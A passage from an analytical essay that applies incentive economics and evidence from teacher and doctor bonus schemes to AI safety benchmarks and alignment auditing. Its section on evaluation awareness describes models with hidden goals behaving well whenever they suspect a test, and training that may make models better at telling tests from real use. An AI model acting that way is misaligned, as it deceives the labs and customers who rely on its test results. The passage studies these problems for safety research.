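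Suppose again that a unit of work on hidden goals is worth three times as much as a unit of work on refusals. The principal can reward the lab either for its score on a noiseless refusal benchmark or for an expert panel's verdict, which weighs both kinds of work correctly but is noisy.

| Score | Effect of one unit of work on refusals / hidden goals | Noise, *r**s*² | Share of possible gain achieved |
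|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | 1 / 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Expert panel | 1 / 3 | 10 | 50% |
| Very erratic expert panel | 1 / 3 | 90 | 10% |

The panel has to become extremely unreliable before the perfectly precise benchmark is as good. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that this let Baker explain the old puzzle of why firms sometimes give little weight to measures with very little noise when they set pay.

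The loss in this example has a different cause from effort substitution. The lab in Baker's model neglects hidden goals because nobody rewards them, and it would have neglected them anyway. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the lab was doing some of that work willingly until refusals brought a larger reward. A real lab may suffer both losses. In Baker's model, rewarding a distorted score does less good than it might, but it does harm only if the angle exceeds 90 degrees, because the added effort then lowers the value on balance.

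A distorted score can even be useful if it offsets another incentive. Kaarbøe and Olsen add a second signal to the model, which affects the agent's reputation but isn't part of any contract. If reputation already leads the agent to put too much effort into one part of the job, a formal score that gives more weight to the other parts can work better than a balanced one. Suppose that public embarrassment already gives labs strong reasons to prevent rude or offensive answers. A safety score that ignored offensiveness would then be distorted, but it might work better than one that included it.

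### Where Goodhart's law fits

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to get worse once it becomes a target. Distortion and gaming can explain it, but noise can't, because rewarding a measure doesn't increase its random variation. Before anyone rewards refusals, the labs that take safety most seriously may both train their models to refuse well and study hidden goals, so the refusal score is informative about the whole of their safety work. Once customers pay for high refusal scores, every lab works on refusals, and a high score no longer distinguishes careful labs from careless ones, even though the benchmark hasn't changed.

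A strong correlation between a score and safety, measured before the score was rewarded, is poor evidence that the score will make a good target, because the correlation reflects what labs happened to be doing then. Baker's angle instead depends on how one more unit of each kind of work would change the score and safety.

Some measures remain useful for years after people start optimizing for them. In *Towards alignment auditing as a numbers go up science*, Sam Marks gives the example of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers who design model architectures compete to lower it, and he observes that they seldom use tricks that lower it without making real progress. In Baker's terms, the angle between the measure and the goal is small, because nearly everything that improves prediction also improves the model in ways those researchers care about. Goodhart's law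 is a good warning about scores with a large angle, but it is hard to find out which safety scores have one.

### Safety benchmarks that rise with capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested whether a lab could raise its safety scores simply by building a more capable model, which is one way to look for distortion. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score.

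Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, adjusted so that higher always meant safer, and compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation. It is 100% if two rankings are identical and −100% if they are reversed. For comparison, they cited a correlation of 81.5% between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, and found an average correlation of 67.5% between capability tests. They counted anything under 40% as low.

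| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger AI systems | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
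| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests disguised by human-written tricks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety, and they argue that benchmarks like the first four in the table make this easy.

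A high correlation means that a lab can expect a better score from the larger model it was going to train anyway. It doesn't mean that truthfulness is unimportant or that TruthfulQA measures it badly. Ren and colleagues reason that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and its scores rise with capability, the property will probably improve without special effort, so safety researchers should work on something else.

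A correlation across models also doesn't prove that capability causes the higher scores. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training. But the correlation for TruthfulQA was still 69.7% among base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as chat assistants, so safety training at that later stage can't fully explain it.

A low correlation with capability suggests that a benchmark measures something other than capability, though not necessarily safety. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. Negative correlations need to be interpreted individually. More capable models in the sample were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, which is a real deterioration. The negative correlation for biological weapons is close to true by definition, since a model that knows more biology will know more dangerous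 biology unless somebody removes that knowledge.

One of the multitask model's more hopeful results can reverse if capability work also raises the safety score. When the invented lab could draw on its capability budget, a reward of 0.5 for measured safety reduced capability work and raised work on hidden goals from 0.50 to 0.75 units. That calculation assumed that capability work did not affect the safety score. If a unit of capability work raises the score as much as a unit of measured safety work, the same reward, which customers meant to pay for safety, increases capability work from 1.00 to 1.50 units and halves work on hidden goals from 0.50 to 0.25. With these numbers, the reward reduces work on hidden goals whenever a unit of capability work raises the score more than half as much as a unit of measured safety work does.

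Ren and colleagues doubt that benchmark designers can prevent this by telling labs how to use their benchmarks. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks ambiguous questions to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Its designers added unambiguous versions for comparison, and scores on those had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless used those scores as a safety metric. Similarly, early measures of how well image classifiers handle blurred or corrupted pictures corrected for a model's general accuracy, but later work moved away from that correction.

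The exact figures come from models of early 2024, such as Llama-3 70B, which newer models have long since overtaken. Ren and colleagues advise repeating the study as training methods change. They left out areas without a well-established benchmark, including trojans, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Their results are good evidence that many popular safety scores were distorted, but they can't show how well anyone could measure progress in finding hidden goals.

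### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model behave differently from how it behaves in use. This is a problem for tests of honesty or hidden goals, but mostly not for capability tests. Labs have reported signs of evaluation awareness in their system cards, the documents they publish about new models. Some models write, in the reasoning before their answer, that the situation looks like a test. Counting such remarks is at best a rough guide to the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing so, or remark on the test without changing its behaviour.

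For refusals, the difference between tests and real use is manageable. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent reads much the same in a benchmark as it does from a customer, and a lab can sample real conversations to see whether the model refuses there too. Hidden goals are harder to test for, because what matters is how the model behaves when it believes nobody is checking. A model with a hidden goal has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test, so the models that labs most need to catch are also the most likely to pass.

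Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and models without one always pass the test. If the test catches 80% of the models with hidden goals, a pass lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to about 2%. If most of those models recognise the test and it catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers the probability only to about 9%, so the customer learns almost nothing. More questions of the same kind won't help, because the model can recognise those too.

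Rewarding the score may make matters worse. When a lab trains a model until it stops lying in honesty tests, the score rises, but the model may have become either more honest or better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use. The second case resembles what Gibbs and colleagues call manipulation, since the model exploits information the testers lack. But here the lab can be misled too, so it can run every test in good faith, publish every result, and still mislead its customers.

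### Whether finding hidden goals can become a score

If good behaviour in a test is weak evidence, researchers can try to measure how well their tools expose a bad model instead. Marks proposed this in *Towards alignment auditing as a numbers go up science*. As in AuditBench, an AI auditor searches for a planted flaw. Researchers repeat the audit with different tools and score each tool by how much it raises the auditor's success rate. For example, someone developing a method for comparing two versions of a model could check whether it helps an auditor discover that training on insecure code has made a model broadly misaligned.

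Marks said that in August 2025 he had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits. The 56 models in AuditBench have since eased that shortage. He also warned that auditors might become good at finding planted flaws but remain poor at finding natural ones, so he suggested testing them on flaws that had emerged on their own in commercial models, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Confirming a flaw is also relatively easy once an investigator has guessed it, so a researcher who knows the answer can spoil the test by nudging the auditor towards it.

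The researcher Richard Ngo thought bad metrics were worse than none, and his objection wasn't only to the quality of this particular metric. He argued that great scientific advances bring new concepts, and that nobody can say beforehand which problems those concepts will solve. Working out in advance which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would settle was about as hard as inventing the theory. If physicists after Galileo had picked a number to improve, they would have missed most of what came later, because they couldn't have known which number mattered. Ngo wanted junior researchers to aim to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and he thought it was healthy that they felt unsure what to work on.

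Marks replied that measurement and understanding often go together. He gave the example of the physicists who built the atomic bomb, who proved their insights were real by causing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists had thought possible. He also thought Ngo's argument, if it worked, would count against proposing any concrete problem, with or without a metric. He shared Ngo's dislike of bad metrics and had criticised other researchers for proposing bad problems, but he wanted Ngo to give a specific reason why the auditor's success rate was a bad metric.

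Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, came closer to giving one, although he found the proposal reasonable overall. His largest concern was that the test models would differ too much from the cases that worry him most. Current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so simply provoking them into misbehaving works very well. He doesn't expect that to work on the more capable systems he fears. A lab could then spend years improving its success rate on test models with techniques that fail on those systems.

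Greenblatt's worry, which bears directly on Baker's angle, is whether the work that raises the success rate would also expose a real hidden goal in a capable model. Marks's suggestion of using natural faults from commercial models would test this only in part, because somebody has already noticed those faults and an auditor's job is to find the ones nobody has noticed.

Fabien Roger expects most auditing methods either to fail almost always or to succeed almost always against a given model, so he cares less about a tool that raises the average success rate from 50% to 60% than about one that succeeds on a model where every other tool fails. On this view, most of the value lies in building difficult test models. Marks agreed that this was the hard part, but takes gradual improvements more seriously than Roger does. A lab rewarded for its average success rate would have little reason to build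 test models that its own tools failed on.

Ngo's general objection is harder to assess because the discoveries he has in mind haven't been made. Ren and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They found that plausible verbal arguments were a poor guide to which safety benchmarks correlated with capability, and concluded that measurement should replace alignment theory in deciding what safety researchers work on. Their evidence shows that intuition about existing benchmarks is unreliable, but it does little to show whether theory can identify dangers that have no benchmark yet, as Ngo wants it to. On the narrower question, Marks himself wrote that the auditor's success rate was the right kind of measure of progress but wasn't yet ready to be used as one.

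### Easy problems and problems nobody can grade

Unmeasured work can disappear even if no lab responds to a reward. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compares alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to report what it really knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob is making progress on something, but it is very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive.

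In this story, the field fills with people like Bob because people like Alice leave. Alice and Bob each do what they set out to do, and nobody shifts effort from one task to another. Reserving staff time for hard problems would counter effort substitution inside a lab, but it wouldn't help much if the people who might have used that time had already left. Wentworth thinks ideas are selected in a similar way, since a lab head who wants to build powerful AI quickly will tend to adopt whichever theory of safety permits it.

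Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and says he isn't trying to convince people who disagree. His model doesn't establish this, and he acknowledges that the easy problems could be the right ones. One reviewer of the post replied that much of what he criticises is sensible prioritisation of problems people can make progress on, and that he was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of researchers in a well-known training programme. Another reviewer found his account of the selection insightful. The selection he describes is plausible even if most of the field isn't working on the wrong problems, and every new score that made Bob's progress easier to see would strengthen it.

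However, research can be hard to score without being hard to judge. In a 2025 essay on using AI systems to do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work can be scored with a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science. No single number measures its quality, but experts can ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether its interpretation predicts the next result, and they have a fairly good record of agreeing. Conceptual research, which includes describing how an AI system might become dangerous, clarifying what agency is, and planning overall strategy, has neither experiments nor formal proofs to settle disputes. People can only think about it and argue, and in comparable fields such as philosophy and futurism their disagreements tend to last.

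The ten-person lab's hidden-goals team mostly does experimental work. No score shows customers how good that work is, but outside experts could judge it, much as the panel did in the example of Baker's model. A researcher who asks whether the team is looking for the right kind of hidden goal is doing conceptual work, and experts might disagree about its worth. In Baker's terms, a panel's verdict on that researcher would be very noisy, and the experts' shared assumptions could also distort it.

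How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work AI safety still needs. Carlsmith reports that some people think only conceptual work counts, while others think it is irrelevant. He expects it to be important for reaching safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But he is cautiously optimistic that experimental work will be enough to build AI systems that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Those systems could then run many experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual research. He also points out that companies have commercial reasons to solve part of this problem, because they need to evaluate hard-to-grade work in many profitable fields. Conceptual questions also sometimes become experimental. For example, researchers discussed deceptive models in theory for years before any model was capable enough for them to test the idea.

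## Teachers and schools rewarded for test scores

A debate about teachers prompted Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and schools are still among the best places to test it. Researchers can give pupils a second exam that doesn't count toward their teachers' rewards, whereas a customer who rewards a lab for refusals has no second measure to show whether work on hidden goals has suffered. If rewarding teachers for results on one exam lowers results on the other, the two kinds of teaching compete, as premise 1 of the crowding-out argument requires. If results on the second exam stay level, the reward has produced a narrow improvement without crowding anything out.

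### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

In 1998 and 1999 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from a list of struggling schools. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compares these schools with 50 others from the same list. The prizes were goods such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21% to 43% of a typical monthly salary. They went to schools whose pupils in grades 4 to 8 did best, or improved most, on the district's exams. Nearly half the participating schools won a prize.

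To discourage teachers from pushing weak pupils out, the charity counted every pupil on the roll at the start and gave anyone who missed the exam a lower mark than guessing would have earned. It also set its own exams, which had no effect on the prizes.

Education researchers usually report such effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile. The table gives the results for the second year, when teachers understood the scheme better.

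| Outcome | Counted towards prizes? | Difference from comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | Yes | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Pupils taking the district exam | Yes | +7.0 percentage points |
| Scores on the district exam | Yes | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Scores on the charity's exam | No | −0.02 standard deviations |
| Teacher attendance | No | +0.2 percentage points |
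| Extra exam preparation sessions | No | +7.4 percentage points |

The differences in attendance and in scores on the charity's exam are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the gain on the district exam is only weakly significant.

Most of the rise in the prize formula came from persuading pupils to sit the exam. Those who took it scored 38 out of 100 on average, while those who stayed away counted as about 13. Each extra candidate was worth 25 points, or 2.06 standard deviations, so a 7-percentage-point rise in participation added 0.144 to the formula. Pupils who sat the exam also scored 0.136 standard deviations higher, but only 59% of pupils sat it, so this added 0.080. Participation accounts for about two thirds of the total, 0.224, which is close to the measured gain. The charity's protection for weak pupils had given teachers an easy way to win a prize. The dropout rate,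 which the charity had hoped to reduce, didn't change.

Some of the remaining gain probably came from exam technique. In preparation sessions, teachers tell pupils not to leave multiple-choice questions blank. On the charity's English exam, pupils at the prize schools improved more on hard multiple-choice questions than on fill-in questions. The prize schools' advantage on the formula disappeared in the year after the prizes ended.

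However, nothing that Glewwe and colleagues tracked got worse. They note that losses might have appeared if teaching narrow skills and teaching broad ones were substitutes. Preparation sessions usually take place in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, so the teachers probably gave up their own time rather than lesson time. The Kenyan results are therefore better evidence of distortion, in Baker's sense, than of effort substitution. Even the distortion is uncertain, because the difference between the gains on the two exams could be due to chance.

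The study also suggests that teachers' reports of their own effort can be unreliable. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed at the prize schools said they had set more homework because of the scheme, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere. Labs may give similarly flattering answers when asked whether a leaderboard has changed their research.

### Cheating and other shortcuts

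Chicago penalised low scores by holding pupils back and putting their schools and teachers on probation. In a 2005 study that Glewwe and colleagues summarise, the economist Brian Jacob found that scores rose, but most in the skills that the high-stakes exam tested. Some schools also raised their scores by placing more pupils in special education. Glewwe and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Kentucky, where Daniel Koretz estimated gains of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards and much smaller gains on another test.

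In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) built an algorithm to detect cheating in Chicago schools by looking for unexpected swings in a class's scores and suspicious patterns in its answers, such as a run of questions that every pupil got right. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. The frequency of cheating appeared to respond strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. In Kenya, by contrast, Glewwe and colleagues found little sign of cheating except at one school, where teachers had colluded with the exam's monitors.

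Other shortcuts are legal. David Figlio and Joshua Winicki found that school districts in Virginia served higher-calorie lunches on the days of important tests.

Cheating and heavier lunches are poor evidence for premise 1, because they take little of a teacher's time away from work such as creative writing. They do harm by making the score less accurate, since a school may give less help to pupils who appear to be doing well. Easy gaming could even reduce effort substitution, because an agent who can raise the score with little effort has less need to take time from other work.

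### Pupils near the pass mark

The neglect of some pupils in favour of others is closer to what the multitask model predicts. The No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 American law, required states to rate schools by the share of pupils who passed standardised exams. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports that a 2010 study by Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach showed that teachers under this law focused on pupils close to the pass mark and relatively neglected those far above or below it.

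Suppose the pass mark is 70 and a teacher has time to raise one pupil's score by three points. The three pupils who could be helped would otherwise score 40, 68 and 95. If the school's rating depends on the pass rate, only helping the pupil on 68 improves it. If the rating depends on the average score, helping any of the three improves it equally, so the teacher can choose the pupil who needs help most.

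The school can measure the neglected work in this case, because all three pupils sit the same exam and it knows their exact scores. The pass rate leaves out most of that information, so a more accurate exam wouldn't protect the pupils on 40 and 95 from neglect. Their teacher also has a nearly fixed amount of time.

### Bonuses in India that helped unrewarded subjects

Muralidharan and Sundararaman designed a bonus scheme to avoid this problem and tested it for two years in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. They randomly assigned 300 schools to three groups of 100. In the first group, each teacher's bonus depended on the progress of their own pupils. In the second, every teacher in a school received the same bonus, based on the school's average progress. Teachers in the third group received no bonuses.

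In the first year, the bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement above five in the average maths and language score. A rise of 12 points would earn a teacher 3,500 rupees, compared with a typical monthly salary of about 8,000. Muralidharan and Sundararaman dropped the five-point threshold in the second year. They set the average bonus at about 3% of a typical teacher's annual salary. Outside examiners ran the tests, checked the pupils' identities and marked the papers centrally.

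| Subject | Rewarded? | Gain after two years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | 0.27 |
| Language (Telugu) | Yes | 0.17 |
| Science | No | 0.11 |
| Social studies | No | 0.18 |

In the second year, teachers knew that pupils would be tested in science and social studies and that these tests wouldn't affect their pay. The multitask model predicts that teachers would neglect those subjects if teaching them competed with teaching maths and language, but pupils improved in both science and social studies.

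Drilling doesn't explain the results well either. In the second year, pupils at bonus schools gained 4.3 percentage points on questions that had appeared in an earlier test and 3.9 on new ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also improved on questions that presented familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Pupils at every starting level improved, as one would hope from a bonus based on the average.

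Muralidharan and Sundararaman then looked at how scores in the unrewarded subjects had improved. They predicted each pupil's maths and language scores from earlier results and background, and treated any progress beyond the prediction as new learning. Once they accounted for this learning, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to science or social studies scores. Pupils had apparently improved in those subjects because they had become better at reading and arithmetic, not because teachers had done anything special in them. The improvement in language was particularly useful in social studies.

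In the second year, science scores at bonus schools were about 0.05 standard deviations lower than the progress in maths and language would suggest. This estimate is only weakly significant, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman treat it as close to zero. If the gap is real, teachers may have put slightly less effort into science, though their pupils still learned more of it.

### Texas pupils in their twenties

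All these results are test scores, but schools exist to do more than raise test scores. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, followed pupils from 1990s Texas high schools until they were about 25. The outcomes they measured included years of work, which schools could not drill pupils for.

Texas rated schools mainly by the share of tenth-grade pupils who passed exams in maths, reading and writing. In 1995 a school needed a pass rate of at least 25% in each subject to avoid being rated "Low-Performing", and the standard rose by five percentage points a year to 50% in 2000. Schools had to meet it separately for groups such as Hispanic and poorer pupils. Local newspapers published the ratings, and a school rated "Low-Performing" faced an evaluation that could lead to layoffs or closure.

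Because the standard kept rising, a school could be safe one year and at risk the next. Deming and colleagues compared pupils who entered the same school in different years. When a school was at risk of the lowest rating, its pupils scored higher in maths and earned more maths credits, including in courses beyond tenth-grade level. They were more likely to attend and finish a four-year college, and at 25 they earned about 1% more. Pupils who had done badly in eighth grade got nearly all the benefit.

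Pressure to earn the higher "Recognized" rating had no such benefit. Test scores didn't improve, and low-scoring pupils took fewer maths credits, got less education and earned less as adults. Deming and colleagues found strong suggestive evidence that schools had classified these pupils as eligible for special education, which removed them from the group whose results counted.

Results differed between the two groups of Texas schools even though both used the same exams and pass marks. A school near the lowest rating had to help more pupils pass an exam in fairly basic maths, which was useful to them later. A school aiming for a high rating could apparently improve its pass rate by excluding the pupils most likely to fail. Penalising schools for excluded pupils, as the schemes in Kenya and India did, might have prevented some of this harm.

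Deming and colleagues can't tell whether Texas pupils would have been better off without ratings. The schools they treat as safe were in the same rating system, so their method can't detect any effect the system had on all schools alike. They also point out that their results don't imply that Texas designed its system well.

### Why the results differ

Rewards can do little damage to unmeasured work partly because people may have slack, meaning they could work more than they do. Muralidharan and Sundararaman adapt the multitask model to a teacher who feels obliged to do a certain amount of work even without a bonus. The teacher can spend time on good teaching or on drilling for exams. A bonus may shift time towards drilling, but it may also get the teacher to work more.

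Suppose a teacher would do five hours of good teaching a day without a bonus, and six hours of nothing but drilling with one. Pupils learn more under the bonus only if an hour of drilling teaches them more than five sixths as much as an hour of good teaching. If the teacher would otherwise have done only two hours of good teaching, drilling needs to teach them just over a third as much. Rewards are therefore safer where people were doing little to begin with, and where working towards the score resembles doing the job well.

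Both conditions plausibly held in India. A national study found that a quarter of teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were actively teaching. Exams are also so central to Indian schooling that good teaching and exam preparation may overlap a great deal. The bonuses didn't improve attendance, but teachers worked harder and more effectively when present.

Slack may explain why neither country saw losses, but it can't explain why only India saw wider gains. About 20% of the Kenyan teachers were absent too, and their prizes didn't change that.

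The structure of the reward may be a better explanation. In Kenya, getting an absent pupil into the exam added about 25 points to the school's score for that pupil, far more than most teachers could add by teaching. In India, a missing pupil counted as no progress in the first year and as a loss of five points in the second. Indian teachers therefore had less to gain from raising participation and more reason to concentrate on what pupils learned. The Indian bonus also paid for each additional point, whereas a Kenyan school got nothing unless it beat enough of its rivals.

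Glewwe and colleagues also suggest that weak rewards shared by a whole school may encourage low-effort tricks, while strong individual rewards encourage lasting improvements. This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry about strong incentives. The Indian results partly support this idea, since pupils gained 0.28 standard deviations where teachers earned individual bonuses and 0.15 where they earned group bonuses. But the group bonuses still produced a clear gain, so sharing the reward can't fully explain Kenya's disappointing results.

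Some of the difference may come from the exams used to check for wider learning. In the first year of the Kenyan scheme, the charity's exam was multiple-choice, like the district's, and the estimated gains on the two were almost the same, at about 0.05 standard deviations, though neither was statistically significant. The gap appeared in the second year, when the charity switched mainly to fill-in-the-blank questions. Pupils may have learned only exam technique, or teachers may by then have learned how to win prizes. In India, some questions in unrewarded subjects were multiple-choice, and Glewwe and colleagues suggest that exam technique may have helped there too.

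The schemes differed in so many ways that no comparison between countries can isolate one cause. *Pay by Design*, which compares formulas for tying teachers' pay to pupils' achievement, reports little evidence on whether theoretically better formulas outperform simpler ones in practice. *Policy Dialogue* (2022), which looks back on twenty years of test-based accountability in American schools, describes a variety of unintended consequences and continuing disagreement about the theory behind it.

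Rewards sometimes have no measurable effect on pupils' learning. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two such results, from trials of performance pay in New York and Tennessee published in 2010. If those rewards were too weak to change how people worked, premise 3 of the crowding-out argument did not hold in those trials.

### When a safety score could help unmeasured work

In India, the rewarded skills contributed to the unrewarded ones. This differs from the complements in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where doing one task makes another easier to do. A teacher who improves a pupil's reading also improves their social studies, even without spending more time on it.

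The invented lab's equations can include this effect. Let *k* be the progress on hidden goals that comes directly from one unit of work on refusals. As before, that unit displaces *g* units of work on hidden goals. The net effect on progress is therefore

change in unmeasured progress = (*k* − *g*) × change in measured work

Unmeasured progress falls only if *g* is larger than *k*. In India, the two unrewarded subjects improved on average by about two thirds as much as the two rewarded ones, so *k* was probably well above *g*. For a lab with *g* = 0.5, progress on hidden goals would increase only if each unit of work on refusals also produced more than half a unit of progress on hidden goals.

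Training a model on a list of harmful requests is unlikely to achieve that. Better reading helps a pupil in every other lesson, but refusing more requests doesn't make a model easier to search for hidden goals. Rewarding labs for how well their auditing tools find planted flaws is more promising, because the same tools might find flaws that nobody planted. If Greenblatt is right that current test models differ too much from the systems he fears, *k* could still be small. Good results on planted flaws would then be like the Kenyan pupils' better scores on multiple-choice questions.

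Safety researchers at a lab presumably have little idle time to put into measured work, unlike the Indian teachers, who were absent a quarter of the time. The Indian result is therefore a better guide to a lab that can expand its safety budget than to one that can't.

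## Doctors, hospitals and nursing homes judged by quality indicators

Doctors record much of what they do, including work that earns them no bonus. Researchers can therefore often test premise 1, that rewarded and unrewarded work compete, by checking whether unrewarded care gets worse when other care is rewarded. In one healthcare case, the reward was a published report card with no payment, much like the public ratings of AI labs.

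### Bonuses for British family doctors

In 2004 the UK's National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which made up to 25% of family doctors' income depend on quality targets. Many targets covered routine tasks for patients with long-term illnesses, such as measuring a diabetic's blood pressure. A practice usually began to earn points for a task after doing it for 40% of the relevant patients, and stopped earning more at an upper limit. In 2007 the maximum score was worth about £31,000 per doctor.

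*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) uses the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to compare 23 rewarded tasks with 19 unrewarded ones. It projects each task's trend forward from the three years before the bonus scheme. In the first year of bonuses, 22 of the 23 rewarded tasks rose above their projections, while the unrewarded tasks as a group stayed in line with theirs. By the third year the unrewarded tasks had fallen below their projections, by 5.6 percentage points overall for tests and measurements.

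Care can improve and still fall short of a projection. Among patients with peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries, the share with a recent cholesterol test rose from 31% before the scheme to 54% in its third year. Doran and colleagues count this as a shortfall because the share would have reached 64% had the earlier trend continued.

The result therefore depends heavily on the projections, and some of them look optimistic. The share of heart patients with a blood sugar test on record had climbed from 27.5% to 52.6% in two years, so it was projected to reach 95.5% four years later, but it reached 85.9%. Growth that fast would probably have slowed anyway, and six of the rewarded tasks also fell short of their projections. The scheme started everywhere at once, so there were no practices without bonuses for comparison. Doran and colleagues checked that the first two years of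 data predicted the third well, but predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting four.

Some readers disputed their conclusion in letters to the journal. Doran and colleagues replied in BMJ's *rapid responses* that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if doctors had started prioritizing the rewarded tasks at just that moment for some other reason. This is a good argument that the bonuses caused the early gains. It is less persuasive about the unrewarded tasks, which fell behind only later.

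*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies of the scheme. The table gives the median difference from the earlier trend, in percentage points.

| Type of task | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Newly rewarded | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Never rewarded | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Reward withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |

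All the figures for never-rewarded tasks come from Doran and colleagues, so the review adds no independent estimate of crowding-out. It does show that simple checks fell 4.3 points behind, while treatments fell only 0.2 points behind. Most of the unrewarded treatment measures were about avoiding unsuitable drugs, which takes hardly any time, whereas a check takes up part of a short appointment. The difference is roughly what one would expect if doctors' time was the scarce resource.

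Stephen Campbell and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England*, reviewed patients' notes from before and after the scheme began. Their earlier follow-up, one year into the scheme, had found that rewarded and unrewarded care improved about equally. By 2007, unrewarded care for asthma and heart disease had declined. Patients also reported seeing their usual doctor slightly less consistently. Lists of completed checks rarely record this kind of continuity, so only a survey was likely to detect the change.

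Some unrewarded care improved. Doctors recorded the weight of patients with osteoarthritis at a rate 11.6 percentage points above the trend, perhaps because they had got into the habit with other patients. Ho and colleagues report similar "halo effects" for smoking advice. They also cite evidence on patients' health, which is relevant to the strong conclusion that rewarding metrics reduces total safety, or in this case total health. By the third year, hospital admissions that good care from family doctors can prevent had fallen by 7.7% relative to unrelated admissions, though other policies may have contributed. Deaths from the conditions the scheme covered fell no faster than expected from trends in comparable countries.

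*Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the scheme's payments with published estimates of the lives and years of healthy life that each task could save, and found no relationship. Some practices probably also gamed the targets. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which the blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were at the target and systematically lower than readings at other times of year.

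### When the payments stopped

In 2014 the scheme stopped paying for some tasks. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) tracked 12 of these tasks, and six that were still paid for, at 2,819 English practices. Performance on all 12 fell within a year. Records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure dropped by 62.3 percentage points, and thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid dropped by 12.1 points. Doctors may have kept giving the advice without recording it, but laboratory results enter the record automatically, so the drop in thyroid tests is better evidence that care changed. *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* (Isles, 2018) reported that thyroid tests were still down by 9.2 points after three years.

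Scotland abolished the whole scheme in 2016 while England kept it, which gave researchers the comparison group that Doran and colleagues lacked. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) found that recorded quality in Scotland fell relative to England on 12 of 16 measures after one year and on 10 after three. Payments for some health checks for people with serious mental illness ended and later returned, and *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* reports immediate changes in uptake both times.

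These results strongly support premise 3, that rewards can be strong enough to move effort, but are much less informative about premise 1. If two tasks compete, ending the reward for one should free up time for the other. Performance on the six tasks that still earned money barely changed, but practices already at the upper payment limits had no financial reason to do more of them. Care that had never earned a bonus would have been a better place to look for a recovery, but none of Minchin and colleagues' 18 measures covered such care.

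The losses after payments ended often matched or exceeded the gains after they began. For 14 groups of similar measures, Ho and colleagues found a typical gain of 1.4 points three years after payments began and a typical loss of 3.9 points three years after they ended. They suggest that payment may have weakened doctors' own motivation, an effect that effort substitution alone wouldn't produce. The more immediate worry for AI is that a lab might stop maintaining a safety behaviour once raters retire the benchmark that tests it.

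### Bonuses for American medical groups

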